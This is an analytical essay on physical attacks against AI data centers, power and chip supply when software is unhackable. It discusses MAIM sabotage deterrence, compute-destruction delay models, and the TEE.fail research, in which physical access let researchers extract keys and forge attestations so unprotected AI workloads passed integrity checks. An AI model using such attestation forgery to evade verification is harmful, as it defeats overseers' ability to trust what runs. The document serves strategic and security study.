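# Physical attacks on data centers, power and networks when software cannot be hacked

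## What secure software protects and what it leaves exposed

Advanced AI systems run on large numbers of specialized chips, most of them in data centers, which are buildings full of servers that draw electricity, give off heat and connect to the outside world through cables. Someone who wants to disable or steal such a system can try to break into its software. They can also mount a physical (or kinetic) attack, using force on the buildings, machines, power supplies or cables.

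Suppose two rival AI systems have software so secure that neither can hack the other. Both still run in buildings that can be found and attacked. Does that exposure give the advantage back to the attacker, and if so, could the owners remove it by spreading the machines out or protecting them better? Attacks on data centers in 2026 provide some direct evidence. Most of the other evidence comes from wars between states, and applying it to AI systems takes some extrapolation.

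Scholars of international relations discuss this kind of advantage in terms of the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to overcome a defender with what the defender must spend to hold out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the concept of this balance to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely conflict is. Defense dominance means that defending costs so much less than attacking that attacks are rarely worthwhile. A rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Other writers have used "offense-defense balance" for the damage an attack does or the influence gained by a threat, and Lohn doubts that any single balance could cover all these meanings. Spending is an imprecise measure, since published cost estimates for offensive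 cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude, but it allows a hack and a missile strike to be compared on the same scale.

Let *S* be the burden on an attacker of disabling a rival's AI system through its software, and *P* the burden of doing it by force. An attacker who cares only about this burden takes the lighter route and bears min(*S*, *P*). Perfect software makes *S* infinite, so the attacker bears *P*, which is at least as much as before. The defender gains nothing if force was already the lighter route. If hacking was lighter, the attacks that still come will be more violent. The system's protection therefore depends almost entirely on *P*, which should include whatever the attacker suffers in return.

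Hacking and physical attacks also often achieve different results, although the formula assumes they are the same. Unlike a missile, a hacker can copy a system's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, without the owner noticing.

### Why digital security might come to favor defenders

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has put the optimistic case most bluntly. A single Firefox release in 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers had the edge until then because a large program has too much code for anyone to search completely, and an attacker who spends months of expert labor needs to find only one flaw. If machines can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert could, that edge shrinks, because a program has a finite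 number of flaws. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

Formal verification goes further than bug-hunting because one proof can exclude a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found yet. A programmer (or now an AI) states a property in precise logic and proves that the code has it, and a computer checks every step. The work used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs run to about 180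 million lines and establish that the libraries will not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.

Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, urged governments to fund provable security because even a very advanced AI attacker can't exploit a flaw that isn't there. At the time, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had been proven secure.

Some people doubt that this will lead to unbreakable systems. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, points out that when a search stops finding flaws, it may just be the wrong kind of search. Some flaws also can't be seen in the code. If a hospital wants only doctors to see certain records, but its program also lets nurse practitioners see them, no proof will catch the error unless someone has written the rule down. In many damaging intrusions, the attacker persuades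 someone to hand over a password instead of exploiting a flaw. Mozilla itself acknowledges a risk that people will no longer be able to understand AI-written code, and that flaws will multiply as fast as machines can find them.

Then there is encryption. A proof can show that a program carries out a cipher correctly, but the cipher's strength is a separate matter, and as Lohn notes, people believe the common ciphers are hard to break without having proved it. Events in 2026 made that gap look serious:

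- In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures that its designers built to withstand quantum computers. It also reported a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.
- On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet now. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US "post-quantum" standards do not share the problem. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

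Unbreakable software is therefore a strong assumption, since it must rule out stolen passwords and deceived employees as well as bugs. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the question of physical attack. If a physical attack is worthwhile against a system with perfect software, it is also worthwhile against the same system with ordinary software, though an attacker might then find hacking even easier.

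### What a proof about software covers

Security engineers usually separate three properties. Confidentiality means nobody can read data without permission, integrity means nobody can change it without permission, and availability means the system works when its owner needs it. For an AI system, this means keeping the weights secret, preventing tampering with the weights and the answers, and keeping the system running.

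The seL4 microkernel shows how far proof can take each of them. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, the part that controls what every other program on the machine may touch. The seL4 project has proved that the compiled kernel, on certain processors, does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that it enforces integrity and confidentiality. Correctness of this sort already rules out buffer overflows, as seL4 explains, along with other errors that plague programs in the same language. (In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, which has long given attackers a way in.)

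seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything the proofs take for granted. Some of the assumptions are about software, such as the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code for one processor family and another 1,200 or so that start the machine up. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing channels, which leak secrets through how long an operation takes. Researchers could in principle close many of these gaps with more proofs.

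The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. For a chip, these conditions include temperature and voltage, so the proofs depend on cooling and power that somebody else has to supply. If the cooling fails and the machine shuts down, the proofs remain valid, but the owner cannot use the machine. Even a stray cosmic ray that changes a value in memory violates the hardware assumption, so the proofs no longer apply to the machine. seL4 acknowledges that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and that people have to check them by other means.

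Availability is listed among the security properties that the seL4 kernel enforces. A kernel can stop one program from taking another's share of the machine. A physical attack threatens a different kind of availability, because a kernel cannot keep the machine running when the electricity stops.

A proof also guarantees only what its theorem states. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about machine-checked proofs in cryptography, where judging whether the theorem is the right one often takes a human expert. For the 123 libraries, a guarantee against crashes on inputs of up to 64 megabytes doesn't cover larger inputs or rule out wrong answers.

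### What an AI system needs to keep running

The weights are the easiest part of an AI system to protect from loss. They are a file, so the owner can keep copies in many places at little cost, while everything else in the system is harder to duplicate.

Chips do the calculation, and a model's weights can't be used without them. The chips need continuous power, which on-site batteries and generators can provide for a limited time if the outside supply fails. Almost all of that power becomes heat, so cooling has to run whenever the chips do. Without it, the chips slow down and then shut themselves off. Network links within a site join thousands of chips into one machine large enough to train or run a big model. Outside links connect that machine to its users, other sites and any equipment it controls. A site that loses its outside links may keep computing, but it can't send the results to anyone.

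Spare parts and maintenance staff become very important in the months after a crisis begins, though they matter little in the first hour. Chips, pumps and power equipment fail even in normal use, and someone has to replace them. To run for years without human help, an AI system would need robots, stocks of parts and factories to do this work, and these would also be exposed to physical attack.

A site needs all these layers at once, so losing any one can stop it. Supply is tight even in peacetime. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investments and names energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. The layers differ in how long a loss lasts. Intact chips can start again when power returns, but an owner who has lost the chips has to find others, and how long that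 takes depends on factories and on any spare capacity elsewhere. Strategists use the term "reconstitution" for repair, replacement and the moving of work to other sites.

Most of these supplies also come from other organizations, which run their own software. An AI company could prove every line of its code correct and still buy electricity from a utility that hackers can shut down. The assumption that software cannot be hacked therefore has to specify whose software it covers. If it covers only the AI system, hackers could still cut the power, but extending it to the suppliers makes it a much larger claim.

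In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, argues that there is a limit to how well defenders can outfight attackers digitally. Steffenson says operators of power grids and water systems should instead identify the functions that must not fail and engineer them so that even a successful attack does only limited harm. This advice is about cyberattacks on infrastructure, but it applies fairly well to physical attacks on AI, where the owner also has to decide which functions must survive and how much loss is tolerable.

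### Destroying, cutting off, seizing and tampering

Physical action can do four things to an AI system, and secure software helps against them to very different degrees.

| Action | Property at stake | What secure software still protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy machines or buildings | Availability, until the owner rebuilds or moves the work | Secrecy of the weights; copies stored elsewhere also survive |
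| Cut off power, cooling or links | Availability, until supply returns | Secrecy and integrity of everything on site |
| Seize machines | Availability at once; confidentiality if the attacker can extract the keys | Encrypted data, as long as the keys stay out of reach |
| Tamper with machines | Confidentiality and integrity, perhaps without the owner noticing | Very little on the affected machines |

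An attacker can destroy or cut off a site from a distance, but seizing or tampering with the machines requires people with physical access, such as an occupying army, a corrupt employee or a dishonest supplier. These attacks also offer more than destruction does, because the attacker can gain a copy of the weights instead of only weakening a rival.

Encryption is the obvious protection against seizure, since a stolen disk of encrypted weights is useless without the key. But a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so it holds the key while it runs. Chipmakers have tried to address this with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that encrypt their own memory and shut out the rest of the machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says they are meant to provide confidentiality and integrity even when an attacker controls all the system's software, and lists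 training proprietary AI models among their uses. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement telling a remote customer that the chip is genuine and its protections are on.

Academic work in 2025 showed that these protections give way to someone with physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, including fully updated Intel machines that the attestation system rated as trustworthy. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000. With the stolen keys they could forge attestations. They ran unprotected AI workloads that still passed the check Nvidia provides for its AI chips, so a customer relying on that check would have seen nothing wrong. The findings came only weeks after two other attacks of the same general kind (The Hacker News, *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel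 Attack*, 2025).

A software flaw this serious would normally get a patch within days, but Intel told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing chips, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, SC Media reported. Both companies treat attacks by people with physical access as out of scope. They have some reason to, because they designed the server versions for data centers whose operators control who comes in. Some users have gone back to relying on physical security. They verify where a processor is and release secrets only to machines in buildings known to be secure.

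TEE.fail shows that once an attacker has both the machine and time to work on it, the owner can't rely on the chip to protect secrets, and better software won't restore that protection. It does not show that a raid on a data center would yield a rival's weights. Chuang and colleagues had complete control of their servers, including the operating system, and had no guards to deal with. Raiders would be working on someone else's machines, which would probably be locked down, and an owner with a few minutes' warning could erase the keys.

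People who accept all of this may still disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Some think physical exposure returns it to attackers, because buildings and power supplies cost more to protect than to damage. The 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on that vulnerability, since states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others think physical attacks can delay an AI system but not defeat it, because the owner can keep copies of the weights and start again on whatever chips survive or can be bought. Still others think secure software matters even if every building stays exposed, because it removes covert options and leaves a rival with open attack, which invites retaliation.

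## The case that physical exposure gives the advantage back to attackers

People who hold this position can accept everything the optimists believe about software. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large AI system depends on data centers that are big, immobile, easy to find, expensive and slow to replace.
2. Weapons that can damage these sites cost very little by comparison.
3. An owner who tried to protect them fully would spend so much money and time that a rival would pull ahead.
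4. So an owner with perfect software has only moved the contest to ground where the owner is weaker.

The claim is that perfect software helps defenders less than it seems to, because physical force remains cheap for attackers. Lohn notes that defense has historically had the advantage in military conflict, so anyone making this claim needs to explain why data centers would be an exception.

### Large, fixed and slow to replace

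Connor Martin argues in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build. He was writing shortly after Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company often likened to Google. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, but sites for advanced AI can be far larger. Iran has threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which was originally planned to cover ten square miles.

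Attackers have plenty of time to prepare an attack on a fixed site. Bombers can leave an air base when a threat appears, as Martin points out, but a data center can't move. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* adds that companies can move their data fairly easily, but not the buildings. Secrecy doesn't help much either. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, satellites can pick out such sprawling complexes, and their need for good energy and water supplies reveals even undisclosed locations.

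A data center's size gives attackers less of an advantage than it first appears, because a bigger site is easier to hit but one drone damages a smaller share of it. Another trait on Martin's list, the tight integration of the systems inside a data center, matters because it can spread the damage. When Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, they also disrupted power and triggered fire suppression, which caused water damage. An owner could limit this by building a campus from independent sections, but they can't be entirely independent because a big training run needs thousands of chips to work as one machine.

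Replacing the chips may be harder than replacing the building. Martin notes that Yandex's supercomputers use US-designed Nvidia chips that Russia can't easily buy again. An American owner could replace them more easily, at least while the chip factories kept shipping.

AI is also concentrating more value in each site. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in June 2026, say a traditional data center might draw 20 megawatts or more, while a single AI training run could soon draw a gigawatt, about fifty times as much. Developers have proposed US campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts. Vogt and Kollars expect these "megacampuses" to become strategic assets that countries have to defend, because an attack on one would also hurt every organization that relies on it.

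They concede, though, that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The strikes of 2026 took place in wars that had already begun. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, calls the Yandex strikes an early sign that militaries will treat data centers as effective and legitimate targets, and expects attacks on them even in conflicts short of war. OBrien made this forecast within about a week of the strikes, before anyone could know how long the damage would last.

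### The price of attacking

The investor Stein (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, that cheap drones have turned the efficiency of large sites into a liability. One big refinery or data center costs less to run than several small ones, but it also gives an attacker more to hit. Drones often cost less than $50,000, but an attack can do millions of dollars in damage. Distance also offers less protection than it used to. In 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike Russian air bases thousands of miles from the border.

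If each drone costs *c* and gets through with probability *p*, the attacker spends *c*/*p* on average for each drone that gets through. At $50,000 per drone, that is $100,000 if half get through and $5 million if one in a hundred does. So even when the defense stops 99% of drones, the attacker comes out ahead if the average hit does more than $5 million in damage. A hit on a site like the Stargate campus, a $30 billion project, could easily do more than that.

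This calculation is a simple version of the cost-exchange ratio, which divides what the attacker spends by what the defender spends or loses in the same exchange. It leaves out what the defender pays for interceptors on top of repairs, and what the attacker pays for intelligence and for launching the drones. It also leaves out retaliation, which may cost the attacker far more than the drones did.

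Stein wants owners to count expected losses from attack as part of the price of a site. In an invented example, if putting a $30 billion campus in one place saves 5%, or $1.5 billion, a 10% chance of losing half of it cancels the saving. Few owners seem to budget this way. Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, reports that physical protection at many data centers gets 5% or less of the construction budget, and sometimes less than 1% when major companies build at scale. The association represents companies that sell such protection, and fences and door controls are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Low spending also fits the opposite conclusion, that physical exposure need not favor attackers, because owners have hardly tried to protect their sites and might be able to do so cheaply.

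Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that data centers can do very little about a bomb from an F-16. But governments rather than data center owners normally provide air defense, so a fair comparison has to include what governments would spend.

Attackers have targets besides the buildings. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps how a country's AI power depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each takes a different length of time to expand, growth stalls when one runs short, and a rival can try to degrade any of them. This seems to favor the attacker, who needs to restrict only one input while the defender has to maintain them all. However, the model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can't show which side would spend less, and each country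 can do the same to the other. The paper compares data centers to airfields, which militaries have long kept on target lists. Air forces still use airfields, so being a target does not make a site useless.

### MAIM and its escalation ladder

The most developed version of the position is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could dominate every other state. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise of restraint, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and this threat would discourage states from trying.

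Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the MAIM proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say the clearest reason for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a state disabling a project that it sees as an imminent threat. MAIM can work even if nobody finds out who the saboteur was, and it doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike. But it does require sabotage to succeed, so the threat would be empty if owners could fully shield their projects.

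"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, describes increasingly aggressive measures. It argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because digital sabotage works well enough. If software could not be hacked, that reason would no longer hold, and physical attacks might become necessary.

| Rung | Purpose | What remains if the AI owner's software is unbreakable |
| --- | --- | --- |
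| Espionage | Learn what a rival is building | Informants and satellite images |
| Covert sabotage | Make a project fail or fall short without revealing why | Corrupt insiders and tampering in the supply chain |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupt a project | Attacks on outside suppliers, if their software is still weak |
| Physical attack | Disable the project by force | Everything |

Insiders and tampering are serious threats. Lawfare points out that old-fashioned spycraft can take far less effort than a complicated hack, and that tampering is much easier at data centers overseas. But someone usually has to recruit the employee or alter the equipment beforehand. If a state learned of a rival's breakthrough and had no agents in place, force might be its only option.

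Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the ladder of escalating measures to signal growing alarm, so that a rival has chances to back down. Secure software would rule out many of the milder measures, so the first unmistakable warning might be a missile strike. Attackers would still be able to stop the project, as this position holds, but they might be much more reluctant to do so.

MAIM's supporters think that owners can't shield their projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Perfect software would fix much of the lax security, but the data centers would still be large and the supply chains fragile.

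Hendrycks and Khoja's last reason is that defending against all of this in the near term would take significant effort, and an owner who made that effort would fall behind competitors who didn't. An owner with enough money for protection might therefore still be unable to accept the delay. This is a good argument, although they don't estimate how long the delay would be, and it is weaker for an owner with a long lead or several years to build. They also advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which suggests that hardening could work.

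### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The arguments above treat the offense-defense balance as fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that it can shift when both sides spend more, even if the technology and the ratio of their budgets stay the same. In their example, half a border wall achieves little because an invader can go around it, so doubling the spending to finish the wall much more than doubles the protection. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

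Searching for software flaws works in a similar way. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender look for them independently with efforts *A* and *D*. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker gets 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, and 25 when each finds 50. The number falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Extra spending helps the attacker at first but eventually helps the defender, which is why Mozilla is optimistic about Firefox.

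This result depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense. They use a model of a warship under attack in which the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

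*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose *P* is 0.8, *Q* is 0.5 and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. An attack with 10 missiles produces 0.2 hits on average, while an attack with 100 produces 2, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. To keep the average at or below 0.2 against 100 missiles, the defender would need four interceptors per missile, or 400 in all, compared with 20 against 10 missiles. Against 1,000 missiles, the defender would need five per missile.

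The attacker's advantage therefore grows slowly with the size of the battle. In this example, an attack 100 times larger raises the number of interceptors needed per missile from two to five. The relative price of missiles and interceptors, which the model leaves out, could easily matter more. A defender with unlimited interceptors might in theory close every gap, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the interceptors would interfere with each other. They conclude that missile defense probably favors the attacker increasingly as both sides add missiles.

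It is harder to judge whether drones favor attackers or defenders. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the airspace around a site. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers of drones would eventually favor the defender. Growing swarms would probably help attackers before they helped defenders.

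If these models apply to AI systems, more spending would eventually favor the defender in software and the attacker in missile warfare. This supports the position better than the price of a drone does, because it implies that the physical problem would get worse as both sides grew richer. It also suggests why data centers might be an exception to the usual advantage of defense. On land, part of that advantage comes from troops behind cover being less exposed than troops who advance, but missiles and drones have no crew to expose.

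But a data center, unlike a warship in the missile model, can have thick walls or spare capacity elsewhere. A single gap can be enough for an attacker in the wall and software examples, but an AI system that runs at twenty sites might survive the loss of one.

### What the position has to show

An attack can change the outcome of a race without doing permanent damage if it delays the leader by more than its lead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics Hendrycks and Khoja answer, think the US and China are probably only months apart in AI. If they are right, a six-month setback could put the leader behind, while a two-week setback probably wouldn't.

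MAIM requires more than that, because Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states could verify what their rivals were doing. Attackers would need to do very lasting damage or be able to strike again whenever the owner rebuilt. They would also need enough warning. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could happen within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

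For physical exposure to favor attackers, protection also has to cost more than attack. The relevant comparison is between the full cost of a successful attack, including the weapons that fail and any retaliation, and the owner's cheapest way to keep the AI system running. A drone being cheaper than a building doesn't settle this, since a brick costs less than a window and most windows are never broken. The owner's cheapest option may not involve protecting the building at all. The Lowy Institute acknowledges that the biggest cloud companies can move work between regions relatively quickly, but argues that this advantage disappears when governments have tied classified military systems too closely to commercial ones.

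## The case that physical attacks delay an AI system but do not defeat it

Cloud companies can move work between regions because a trained AI system, unlike a refinery, is mostly information. A system with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the owner keeps ten copies in ten places, the system keeps all its abilities when a missile destroys one of them. An unfinished training run can also survive, because developers save the weights at intervals. If they send those snapshots off-site, they lose only the work done since the last snapshot when a strike hits.

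On this view, force can reduce an owner's capacity to run and improve an AI system, but it can't destroy the system, and the owner can recover the lost capacity. The owner can buy new chips, assign the surviving ones to the most important project, and get more out of each chip as algorithms improve. Wildeford and Delaney use part of this argument against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointing out that owners can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. They also doubt that a state could be confident enough in an attack to threaten one credibly.

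Every copy of a model is also something a rival could steal. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Software that cannot be hacked would close the easiest route to theft, but someone would still have to guard the drives. Encryption protects a backup better than a running system, because the owner can keep the backup's key somewhere else.

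### What copies cannot replace

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that gains in efficiency have not made compute less important to leadership in AI (CNAS, 2025). It lists three things that compute makes possible: training the most advanced systems, running them at scale, and doing the experiments that lead to better methods. Copies of a system's weights do not provide any of these.

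Suppose an owner has enough chips to run a million copies of an AI system at once, and an attack destroys 90% of the chips. The system is as capable as before, but only 100,000 copies can run. Research done by the copies would slow down, and most customers who rely on them would get no answer. An army that relied on the system to plan its air defense might lose a battle that week even if the weights were safe. So whether an attack "defeats" an AI system depends on what the owner needed it for and when. The argument that attacks only delay a system is strongest when the contest is a race lasting years, which is the kind of contest MAIM's supporters have in mind.

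### A model of how long the delay would be

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on compute would set back the US and China on the way to superintelligence. It relies on effective compute, a measure that counts better software as if it were extra chips. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* explains that better software lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. An improvement that halves the compute needed is therefore equivalent to doubling the number of chips.

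The strike model works in four steps:

1. The author sets a target, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI system at some milestone, such as superintelligence.
2. A forecast of global compute, combined with public data on large clusters of chips, gives each country's supply over time. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute and has 9% by the time of the attack, because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
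3. A separate model of software progress estimates how quickly algorithms improve with the compute available.
4. The author removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

The scenarios differ in how much the attacker destroys and for how long.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal, data centers only | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
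| Minimal, chip production only | Most of the future supply, for years | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both at once | A similar peak, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays than a single attack causes |

Destroying as much as 90% of a country's compute barely changes when the country reaches superintelligence, because compute is growing so quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. When an industry grows this fast, most of the compute it will have in two years hasn't been built yet, so an attack today can't destroy it.

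Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. Say a country's compute triples every year, an attack destroys 90% of it, and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. Right after the attack, the country has as much compute as it had 25 months earlier. A year later it has 70% of what it would have had, which puts it only four months behind schedule. After two years it has 90% and is about five weeks behind. (This understates the harm somewhat, since the country also missed out on a lot of research in the meantime.)

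If the attack also cuts the supply of new chips by 90%, the country has a tenth of its planned compute in every later year too, and it stays 25 months behind for as long as the shortage lasts. This is why attacks on chip production have a much larger effect in the model. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and the author estimates that losing them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years.

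Cutting off a country's future chips matters most while it still lacks the compute it needs, but at that stage there is little evidence that its AI will become dangerous. By the time the evidence is convincing, most of the necessary chips are already in data centers. An attacker who waited would have to hit those data centers as well, which is the medium scenario.

Across all the scenarios, the author suggests treating physical attack as a delay of roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years, even with continued strikes on new compute. Such delays fall far short of denial, which would keep a rival from ever reaching its goal. By the author's conservative count, a delay of this length would require striking several dozen targets, most likely in the territory of a nuclear power. This would be especially hard for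 China, which would have more sites to destroy than the US would and less ability to strike far from home. Damaging the world's chip supply would also hurt China's own AI companies, which depend heavily on imported chips.

### Pooling the chips that survive

In peacetime, a country's compute is spread among many companies, and much of it serves customers. After a major attack, a government could take most of what was left and give it to one project. In one model of this, the leading project gets 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of whatever the country adds later, and uses all of it for AI research.

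How much this helps depends on how small the project's share was to begin with. Let *s* be the leading project's share of national compute before the attack, *r* the fraction of that share it spent on research, and *f* the fraction of the country's compute that the attacker destroys. The project's research has more compute after the attack than before it if

0.9 × (1 − *f*) > *s* × *r*

If the project had 20% of the country's compute and spent 63% of that on research (in the model, customers use 37% of the leading company's compute), the right-hand side is 0.126. The attacker would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's compute to leave the project with less research compute than it started with.

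In the model, pooling compute nearly offsets the effect of the medium attack. If an attack hits only chip production, pooling could even leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A blockade meant to slow American AI might therefore speed it up if it frightened the US government into nationalizing the industry.

Pooling probably wouldn't go this smoothly. The chips would be of different types, in different places and owned by different companies, and it is uncertain how well a developer could train one system across all of them. The companies' customers would also lose service, which could do a lot of economic damage in a country that depended on AI. Still, a government that believed it was in a race for survival would probably accept that damage.

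### Would the money keep coming?

The author assumes that the country under attack keeps paying for data centers on the original schedule, but admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to back buildings that a rival had promised to destroy. A government could step in, but it would have to find both the money and workers willing to build on sites that might be hit again.

The length of the delay depends heavily on this assumption. In the example where compute triples every year, the country is four months behind schedule a year after losing 90% of its chips. If the attack also scares off half the planned investment, so that only half as many new chips arrive, the country is 11 months behind after one year and still almost nine months behind after two. In that case, a one-time attack has a lasting effect even if it doesn't damage any chip factories. The data centers hit in 2026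 offer some evidence on repair times, but none of them belonged to a country that was racing to build superintelligence.

The model also omits attacks on anything other than compute. An attacker who had already decided on war might target the other inputs on Clancy and Naugle's map, such as electricity. The author accepts that states could turn to such targets if attacks on compute proved too weak. The estimate of one to five years therefore applies only to attacks on chips and chip production, and recovery from a wider war could take longer.

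### Would algorithms keep improving?

Better algorithms are the hardest part of recovery for an attacker to stop, because physical attacks cannot destroy an idea once enough people know it. Recent evidence suggests that algorithms matter even more than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

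That number is small enough that an owner who lost every large site might still train a frontier system at a medium-sized one, provided the researchers already knew how. A top AI chip from 2023 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so 32,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in three months. A one-gigawatt campus could hold several hundred thousand. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A military planner looking for targets would have much the same problem. But a commenter pointed out in reply that Kaplan's claim covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have needed more operations.

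Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, then an owner who has lost a fraction *f* of the chips, and gets no new ones, needs this many years to regain the same effective compute:

ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*a*)

For a 90% loss, the wait is 25 months if *a* is 3, an older estimate based on data from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts *a* at about 6, which shortens the wait to 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60, which implies a wait of seven to ten months. The highest figures are less relevant here, though, because they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. An owner with backup copies still has that capability and needs to reach one that nobody has.

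There is a more serious problem with this calculation. It assumes that algorithms improve as fast after the attack as before, but researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

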